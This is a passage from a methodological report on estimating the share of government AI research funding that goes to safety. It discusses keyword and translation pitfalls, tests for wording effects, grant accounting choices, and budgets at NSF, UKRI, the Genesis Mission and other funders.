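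A useful check is to delete the words about safety and see what remains. The first abstract still describes the same project without its second sentence, but the second abstract has no project left once the danger to people is removed, even though it never uses the word "safe". A real safety aim usually comes with something the researchers will measure, build or prove.

Where a phrase appears also matters. Xie and colleagues compared the wording of NIH grants with enrollment in their clinical trials. When a grant's title named Black populations, the share of Black participants was 60 percentage points higher than in trials whose grants did not name them. When only the rest of the summary named them, the share was 30 points higher. Because mentions outside the title were still informative, an analyst shouldn't discard every brief mention.

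The House Science Committee Democrats suggest recording each grant's primary and secondary goals, and separately marking activities that respond to a legal requirement. An analyst could similarly mark any sentence in an AI grant that merely repeats the language of the call. If these sentences become common just after a funder starts asking for "trustworthy AI", much of the apparent growth in safety research is probably due to the new call.

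### Safety and security in other languages

Like *anquan* in Chinese, the German *Sicherheit* and the Spanish *seguridad* cover both safety and security. Suppose a Chinese database has 1,000 AI grants of equal value, 100 of which contain *anquan*. An analyst translates the abstracts into English with software and searches for "safety":

| What *anquan* refers to | Grants | Translated as "safety" |
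|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm from AI systems | 20 | 12 |
| Using AI to protect networks and data | 50 | 5 |
| Using AI to make mines, roads or food safer | 30 | 28 |
| **All** | **100** | **45** |

The true safety share is 2%, but searching the Chinese text for *anquan* gives 10%, and searching the translation for "safety" gives 4.5%. The translated search also misses eight of the 20 relevant grants. Another program might translate *anquan* as "security" more often and produce a different total from the same records, so it helps to translate a sample with two programs and compare the results.

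It is better to search in the original language for more specific phrases, such as *jiazhi duiqi* (value alignment), and then read the matches. A fluent speaker should choose the phrases, because each language produces different search errors. German *Unsicherheit* means uncertainty, so a search for "sicherheit" that ignores word boundaries will return grants on statistics. A search for *Sicherheit* as a whole word will miss compounds such as *Verkehrssicherheit* (road safety).

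Even searching for identical characters can give totals that aren't comparable. The two characters for the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, also form the Japanese word *anzen*, which mostly means safety. Japanese researchers usually call computer security *sekyuriti*, so the same search would return far more security research from China's NSFC than from Japan's KAKEN.

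### Tests for wording effects

The quickest test is to search every year twice, once with a fixed list of terms from the first year and once with a list updated from recent papers and grants. If growth differs greatly between the two searches, as in the example of 2.5-fold and eightfold growth, changing vocabulary is affecting the result. Similar growth makes that less likely. Combining the lists usually gives a better series than either alone, provided the analyst checks a sample from each year for irrelevant grants.

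Placebo terms are words unrelated to safety whose use depends on the same writing habits. If "safety" and promotional words such as "transformative" both appear in 50% more abstracts than before, the likely explanation is a change in how people write abstracts. If only "safety" has become more common, the analyst can rule out a general change in style, but applicants may still be copying the word from a funding call.

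A test for political screening should use placebo terms that resemble the targeted ones but were not targets. Xie and colleagues compared groups that the 2025 policy targeted with groups it did not, such as veterans, athletes and twins. In revised summaries, the group's name disappeared from 62.5% of the sentences about targeted groups and 19.4% of those about the other groups. A gap like this suggests screening rather than ordinary editing. The test should use only grants that continue from one year to the next, because cancelled grants could otherwise produce the same gap.

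Blind re-reading tests the research more directly. The analyst mixes old and new AI grants, removes the dates and programme names, and asks two people to sort them with the same written guide. If safety's share doubles in the keyword search but stays about the same in the readers' sorting, the increase probably comes from the wording. The sample has to include grants that the search did not select, since the search depends on the wording. Replacing words such as "safe" and "trustworthy" with a neutral marker also makes the readers pay more attention to the methods.

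This test needs a large sample when safety grants are rare. If the readers found 15 safety grants among 300 old ones and 18 among 300 new ones, the 95% confidence interval would still include a doubling of the share. If they found 50 and 60 in samples of 1,000 each, the interval would exclude a doubling. Where an agency has edited the abstracts, the readers also need the earlier versions or the papers the projects produced.

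The last test is for abstract length, because a longer text has more chances to include a search term. If each sentence has a probability *p* of mentioning safety in passing, the probability that an abstract of *n* sentences contains at least one mention is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each sentence in an abstract has a 1% chance of matching the search, an abstract of 10 sentences has a 9.6% chance of at least one match, and an abstract of 20 sentences has an 18.2% chance. Doubling the length of abstracts can therefore almost double the number that match, assuming that the sentences are independent.

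To check for this, the analyst can compare only abstracts of similar length or search only the first 150 words of each. If most of the growth disappears, longer abstracts probably caused it. *A thirty-year trend of increasing clinical orientation*, a study of NIH's funding announcements, adjusted for length. Terms related to humans still became significantly more common in announcements outside the agency's standard R01 grants, so longer texts could not explain that trend. But the adjustment can hide real growth if longer abstracts give researchers room to describe safety work they previously had to leave out.

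## Turning grants into sums of money and comparing countries

After sorting the grants and checking the wording, the analyst still has to add up the amounts. The rules for adding them up can change the safety share several-fold, even if everyone agrees on how to label every grant.

Suppose an agency's whole AI portfolio consists of five invented awards:

| Award | Amount |
|---|---|
| A. Safety | $1.2m |
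| B. Safety, half paid for by a private foundation | $0.8m |
| C. Capability, with a secondary safety aim | $2.0m |
| D. Computing facility | $10.0m |
| E. Application | $3.0m |
| **Total** | **$17.0m** |

Four reasonable rules give these results:

| Rule | Safety money | All AI money | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each award in full under its primary focus | $2.0m | $17.0m | 11.8% |
| Do the same, but leave out private money | $1.6m | $16.6m | 9.6% |
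| Count half of award C as safety | $3.0m | $17.0m | 17.6% |
| Use primary focus, but leave out the facility and the application | $2.0m | $4.0m | 50% |

Most of the spread comes from the denominator, because the facility and the application account for $13 million of the $17 million. The rules can also be combined; for example, counting half of award C and leaving out D and E gives 75%.

### Award totals and yearly spending

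An analyst can count a whole grant in the year it was awarded or spread it over the years of the research. Award totals show what the funder decided, while yearly spending shows how much research was going on. If an agency awards $9 million in three-year safety grants in 2024 and none afterwards, award totals fall to zero in 2025, but yearly spending stays at $3 million through 2026 and doesn't show that the agency has stopped awarding grants until 2027.

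Award totals are usually better for questions about policy, but they vary widely from year to year and often need averaging over a few years. They also overstate spending on cancelled grants. If NSF ended a grant halfway through, part of the original award never reached the researchers.

The amount obligated so far is a poor substitute for either measure, because a new five-year, $1 million grant that NSF funds in stages might show only $200,000. A series built from obligated amounts can therefore seem to fall in recent years just because the newest grants are not yet fully funded.

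The choice matters most for facilities, which usually last longer than grants. If the four invented research awards each run for four years and the computing facility lasts for ten, yearly spending is $0.5 million on safety and $2.75 million on all AI, so the safety share rises from 11.8% to 18.2%.

### Overheads

Most grants pay for some of a university's general costs, such as buildings and administration, as well as for the research itself. Funders have different rules for these overheads. Suppose a project has direct costs of $300,000:

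| Funder's rule | Recorded grant |
|---|---|
| US agency, with a negotiated overhead rate of 55% | $465,000 |
| Japan's Grants-in-Aid, which generally add 30% | $390,000 |
| Horizon Europe, which generally adds 25% | $375,000 |
| UK research council, which usually pays 80% of a project's full cost (here, $465,000) | $372,000 |

The US grant is 25% larger than the British one for the same research. This difference affects comparisons of total spending between countries, but it hardly affects the share of a single agency's spending that goes to safety, because the agency's safety grants and its other grants get similar overheads.

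Changes in overhead rates can also distort a trend. UIDP's *U.S. OSTP and Genesis Mission Updates* (2026), a briefing from a US network of universities and companies, describes a report in which the White House science office asks agencies to "rein in" overhead payments. If the rate in the example fell from 55% to 15%, the grant would shrink by 26% even though the money for the research itself stayed the same.

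### Shared projects and mixed aims

Adding up the amounts works for NSF's collaborative projects, but it can count money twice when one university receives the whole grant and passes part of it to another. NSF's database has a single record for such a grant, but the second university may list its part in its own research information system, and USAspending publishes these subawards separately. An analyst who combines these sources should count only the original award.

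Grants with mixed aims are harder to count because the records rarely divide the budget by aim. Counting half of award C as safety is simple but arbitrary. It is more honest to give both extremes, which in the invented portfolio are a safety share of 11.8% if none of award C counts and 23.5% if all of it does. FAS similarly gave separate figures for primary and partial focuses.

### Public and private money in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

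NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme is a real example of award B, because public and philanthropic money funded the same grants. In its call for proposals, NSF planned to fund about nine projects a year with $20 million, split equally between fiscal years 2023 and 2024. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

The $20 million was planned spending, so it shouldn't go into a total of awards. NSF announced $10.9 million for the first 11 projects, slightly more than it had planned for one year. Six of the 11 involve more than one university. Counting each university once for every project it takes part in gives 18, so the database could contain up to 18 records for these projects.

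The last deadline for proposals was in January 2024, and NSF now lists the programme as archived. An analyst can get the total for the second round from the award records. Most of those awards should be easy to find because NSF told applicants to begin their proposal titles with "SLES".

Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which was to pass the money on to researchers through the programme. The public share depends on how that grant relates to the $20 million:

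| | Public money | Private money | Public part of Augusta University's $270,913 grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $5m is part of the $20m | $15m | $5m (25%) | About $203,000 |
| The $5m is on top of the $20m | $20m | $5m (20%) | About $217,000 |

The last column assumes that the private money was spread evenly over the awards. If NSF used it for particular projects, some grants would be entirely publicly funded and others largely privately funded. NSF would have to supply the breakdown, but this uncertainty is small compared with that from the other choices here. Counting the private money as public would overstate public spending on the programme by 25% to 33%.

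Private money should be subtracted from both the safety total and the AI total. Leaving it in both tends to make governments look more interested in safety than they are, because foundations concerned about AI risk fund safety research but not ordinary capability research.

The programme's total also leaves out research on securing AI systems against adversaries, because the call excluded it. Projects on adversarial training, like the one at Michigan State, would probably have needed funding from elsewhere.

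### Computing facilities and applications

Classing a computing facility entirely as capability research, as FAS did with university clusters, is a reasonable default when nobody knows who uses it. If usage records exist, the analyst can divide the cost according to what the users work on. If safety researchers used 5% of the invented facility's time, $0.5 million would move to safety, and safety's share would rise from 11.8% to 14.7%.

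An estimate of how much of a government's total AI spending goes to safety should include grants for applications, such as using AI to find new drugs. A comparison of safety with capability research should leave these grants out, since they compete with neither.

The best solution is to publish the share with both denominators. For the invented portfolio, an analyst would report 11.8% of all AI money and 50% of the money for research on AI itself. Readers can then see that the agency spends most of its AI money on computers.

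### Checking the total against NSF's own figures

An agency's budget documents provide an independent check on the denominator. If the grants add up to $300 million and the agency reports $340 million for AI, the search may have missed some grants, or the agency may be including spending other than research grants, such as education.

Official figures also disagree. The totals in NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of its fiscal year 2026 budget request, differ from those in NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the latest annual report from the programme that coordinates federal computing research. NITRD distinguishes "core" AI research from cross-cutting research, in which AI is only part of work on another subject, such as robotics or cybersecurity.

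| NSF's AI spending according to | Fiscal year 2024 | Request for 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | $635.7m | $655.2m | +3% |
| NITRD, core AI only | $550.0m | $412.0m | −25% |
| NITRD, core and cross-cutting AI | $824.9m | $516.7m | −37% |

NSF's figures show the 2026 request as a small increase, while NITRD's show a deep cut. Timing could explain part of the difference for 2024, because NSF gives its "current plan" and NITRD gives the final budget. NSF also warns that its AI funding may overlap with other topics. Neither point explains why the two figures for the 2026 request differ by more than $138 million. An analyst should use one series throughout, because a trend that starts with one and ends with the other would be meaningless.

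FAS sampled only NSF's computing directorate, which had $342 million of the agency's AI money in 2024, or 54%, according to the NSF document. The other 46% was in directorates such as engineering, mathematics and physical sciences, and technology partnerships. If trustworthy AI is less common in those directorates, its share of NSF's whole AI budget is below the 10–15% that FAS found.

### What the federal AI budget includes

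NITRD's report covers all the agencies that take part in the programme:

| Federal AI research | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | $2,237m | $2,357m | $1,834m |
| Cross-cutting | $1,674m | $1,834m | $989m |
| **Total** | **$3,911m** | **$4,191m** | **$2,823m** |

The report's AI category has six areas of focus. One of them, the "security and resilience of AI systems", includes research on making AI easier to interpret, control and steer, but also defence against cyberattacks that use AI. NITRD gives no amount for any of the six, so the report can provide the total for calculating safety's share of AI spending, but the amount spent on safety has to come from another source.

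The dedicated NSF programme's share of AI spending depends heavily on the denominator. The $10 million planned for 2024 was 1.6% of NSF's own AI total, 1.2% of NITRD's total for NSF and 0.26% of the federal total. None of these percentages measures the full share spent on safety, because the $10 million excludes safety grants from general programmes.

Cross-cutting research makes the biggest difference at NIH, where AI spending in 2024 was $290 million counting only core research and $1.27 billion including cross-cutting research. Computing facilities have their own category, for which agencies requested $1.43 billion in 2026. NITRD counts only $153 million of this towards AI. Counting all of it would raise the AI total by 45%, to about $4.1 billion.

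Older NITRD figures are not directly comparable with those in the new report. NITRD previously reported spending of $2,978 million for 2024, almost a billion dollars less than in the new report. It described the older figure as nondefence spending, while the new one includes about $806 million for the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. That may explain most of the gap, although the older list of agencies also included some defence offices.

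The 2026 figures also show what was requested rather than what agencies spent, so the apparent 28% fall in AI research between 2024 and 2026 was a proposal. *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, reports that Congress largely preserved core research funding for 2026. Only the 2024 column contains actual budgets, so it is the safest denominator for now.

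### The $5 billion Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a US government effort, launched in November 2025, to use AI for scientific discovery. In July 2026, the White House announced a total of more than $5 billion for it (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026), which is larger than the whole federal AI research budget for 2024. The announced challenges include finding the causes of chronic disease, managing the electricity grid and designing weapons components. None is about making AI systems safe. The closest is a plan to detect biological threats with AI, which ETO's definition would exclude because the threats exist independently of AI.

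Genesis is therefore mostly application research. It belongs in a denominator that includes applications, but $5 billion a year would overstate it, because the commitments cover more than one year and include datasets and access to facilities as well as research awards. UIDP reports that NIH's part is over $1.2 billion of 2026 and 2027 money "aligned" with the mission, and that the Department of War's is over $200 million for 2026 and $1.3 billion for 2027. As of July, Congress had appropriated only about $300 million specifically for Genesis.

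Much of the rest would come out of existing budgets. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. NSF has also invited researchers to submit Genesis-related proposals through its existing programmes. If a project that NSF would have funded anyway gets a Genesis label, adding the mission's funding to NSF's total counts that project twice.

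Suppose the US had spent $200 million on AI safety in 2024, an invented figure. That would be 5.1% of NITRD's total. Adding $5 billion to that total would cut the share to 2.2%, while adding only the $300 million would cut it to 4.7%. A Genesis grant that moves money from other AI research wouldn't change the total, but one that replaces non-AI research would raise it.

Private contributions, like the credits for Britain's biosecurity lab, do not belong in a total for public spending. This excludes the more than $800 million in support from partners that the Department of Energy (2026) announced, which includes cash, computing credits, access to AI models and expertise. *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, reports that one of these partners, Google, promised $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits.

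Secondhand accounts can confuse a program's headline figure with the amount awarded in grants. Skinner, writing for the US innovation group SSTI, describes the first 278 Genesis projects as sharing up to $5 billion, or about $18 million each. But AIP reports that the largest award is $60 million, about a fifth of the money, which implies a total of roughly $300 million, or $1.1 million per project. Dividing a total by the number of grants is a quick way to catch such mistakes.

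### The UK's £1.6 billion for AI

In February 2026, UKRI published its first AI strategy, backed by £1.6 billion. "Responsible and trustworthy AI" is one of the strategy's six priorities, but UKRI has not given an amount for it. As with NITRD's report, an analyst can use it only for the denominator.

According to UKRI's budget document, the £1.6 billion covers four financial years, from April 2026 to March 2030, and consists of £1,133 million for research on government priorities and £452 million for supporting companies. Spending rises from £244 million in the first year to £524 million in the last, so dividing the total by four would overstate the first year by more than 60%.

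The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* notes that the £1.6 billion includes work UKRI will do for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and that there is "significant additional AI investment" elsewhere in UKRI's budget. For example, a mathematician who wins an ordinary research council grant to study neural networks could be paid from the £3.3 billion for research that applicants propose themselves. The budget also has a separate £750 million for a national supercomputing service in Edinburgh, which will serve AI researchers along with many others.

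UKRI has reorganised its budget around broad aims instead of research councils, and it warns that the new budget can't be compared directly with earlier ones. An analyst who wants a spending trend will have to calculate it from individual grants.

DSIT (2025), the science department's research spending plan, gives the AI Security Institute £60 million a year for the same four years, or £240 million. That is 13% of the £1,824 million total when combined with UKRI's budget, or 19% if the extra £120 million that Hürriyet Daily News reported in October 2026 falls within the same period. Neither percentage is a safety share for the UK, because the numerator is the whole budget of one institute and the denominator leaves out UKRI's other AI research, defence research and most computing.

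Headlines about AI safety funding need the same care as those about AI funding. *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (Collins, 2026) reports a package of about £600 million, the largest part of which is for biosecurity. The package includes £65 million to develop countermeasures against pathogens. These may protect people from misuse of AI, but they would work equally well against a natural epidemic, so most definitions would not count this money as AI safety research.

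### What a comparison across countries needs

Spending has to cover the same 12 months before countries can be compared. The US fiscal year starts in October, the British and Japanese years start in April, and the EU and China budget by calendar year. To convert UKRI's AI funding to a US fiscal year, an analyst can add half the funding from each of the two British years that overlap it. For US fiscal year 2027, that is half of £244 million plus half of £363 million, or about £304 million. The unadjusted figure for the British year starting in 2026 is £244 million, which is 20% lower.

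The analyst then has to convert the currencies. Market exchange rates show what money would buy abroad, but researchers spend most of a grant at home, and salaries differ widely between countries. Purchasing-power parity (PPP) is an exchange rate that allows for local prices:

$$\text{spending in comparable dollars}=\frac{\text{spending in local currency}}{\text{PPP rate}}$$

Suppose the market rate is 7 yuan to the dollar, but goods and services that cost $1 in the United States cost 3.5 yuan in China. A grant of 7 million yuan is worth $1 million at the market rate and $2 million at the purchasing power parity (PPP) rate. The PPP figure is a better guide to how many researchers the grant can hire, but a worse guide to how much computing it can buy, because advanced chips cost about the same everywhere, or more where export controls apply.

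Converting currencies doesn't change the share of AI money that goes to safety. If China spent 5% of its AI money on safety, the share would be 5% in yuan or dollars, because the exchange rate cancels out. This is a good reason to compare countries' shares before their totals. Inflation mostly cancels out too, as long as the safety and AI money come from the same year.

Getting similar coverage across countries is harder. An analyst might fairly compare NSF with the UK's research councils and Japan's Grants-in-Aid, because all three mainly fund academic research. The analyst also needs one definition of safety and readers who can apply it in each language, since translating the search terms can change the results. The OECD's approach of running the same code inside each agency would improve consistency, but someone would still have to check samples from every country.

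For international programmes, each country should count only what its own government pays. GovCon Wire reports a $1 billion Genesis partnership between the US Department of Energy and Japan. If each country counted the whole sum, their combined total would be $1 billion too high.

### A comparison of institute budgets from 2024

The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) illustrates how these differences can undermine a comparison. The Center, a US advocacy group, compared the announced budgets of AI safety institutes and found that the US budget was the smallest, at no more than $10 million, behind those of the UK, the EU, Canada and Singapore. It concluded that US investment in safety did not match its investment in advancing AI.

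The Center was probably right that the US institute was short of money, but the budgets it compared covered different lengths of time. According to its notes, the EU had not specified a period, so the Center assumed five years. When the Center adjusted for time, it called the US "middling at best" instead of last. It converted the amounts to US dollars but didn't mention local prices.

More seriously, an institute's budget is only part of a country's spending on safety. NSF planned to award $10 million through Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in fiscal year 2024 alone, as much as the institute's maximum budget. The Center also compared the institutes' public budgets with private investment in AI. A government can't control the size of its private sector, so a country with large AI companies will tend to look negligent on this measure whatever its government does.

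Newer figures have the same weakness. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the budget of the US institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as $11 million, with a request for $28 million in 2027. The British institute's planned £60 million a year is about $80 million, or seven times the American centre's $11 million. That ratio is a fair comparison of the two organisations' budgets but a poor measure of the two countries' priorities. The British institute also funds outside researchers, which in the United States is largely NSF's job, and the American centre's plans include promoting the adoption of American AI abroad, which isn't safety work.

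### Which countries' safety shares can an analyst compute now?

Nobody can yet compute a reliable national safety share for the United States, the UK, the EU, China or Japan, although it is possible for some individual funders. In the table, "moderate" confidence means two careful analysts using the same written definition would probably get similar results.

| | Best share available now | Confidence in that share | Confidence in a national share |
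|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSF | Moderate | Low |
| United Kingdom | UKRI | Low to moderate | Low |
| European Union | Horizon Europe | Moderate | Very low for Europe as a whole |
| Japan | Grants-in-Aid | Low to moderate | Very low |
| China | NSFC, for completed projects | Low | Very low |

**United States.** Safety spending can be estimated most reliably for NSF, because its records have abstracts, the FAS study provides a tested method, and official totals are available to check the results against. An analyst would need to repeat the study with newer grants and a larger sample. An estimate of safety's share of AI spending across the whole federal government would be much less certain. NITRD's total is a usable denominator, but the safety work of the military and intelligence agencies is mostly not public.

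The UK government has published the budgets of its main safety programmes, but there is no matching total for AI spending outside UKRI. An analyst can compute safety's share of UKRI's own AI spending, though gaps in Gateway to Research make that figure less certain than the one for NSF.

**European Union.** CORDIS may be the easiest of the five databases to use, partly because it lists the EU's contribution separately from the total cost, which removes most of the co-funding problem. The result would cover Horizon Europe but not the member states' own programmes.

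**Japan.** A Japanese-speaking team could sort the Grants-in-Aid in KAKEN, which records direct costs and overheads separately. The scheme leaves out strategic AI programmes and national institutes, so the share of its funding that goes to safety could be much higher or lower than the national share.

**China.** An analyst could estimate a safety share for NSFC, but the estimate would be several years out of date because newer grants lack abstracts. NSFC also funds only part of China's public AI research, so a low measured share would be very weak evidence that China neglects AI safety.

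The most defensible international comparison is currently between NSF and Horizon Europe. Both have reasonably complete records with searchable descriptions in English, so an analyst could apply the same definition to each. Horizon Europe funds more companies and more applied projects, so the comparison should use research on AI itself as the main denominator and also report the figure with applications of AI included in the denominator.
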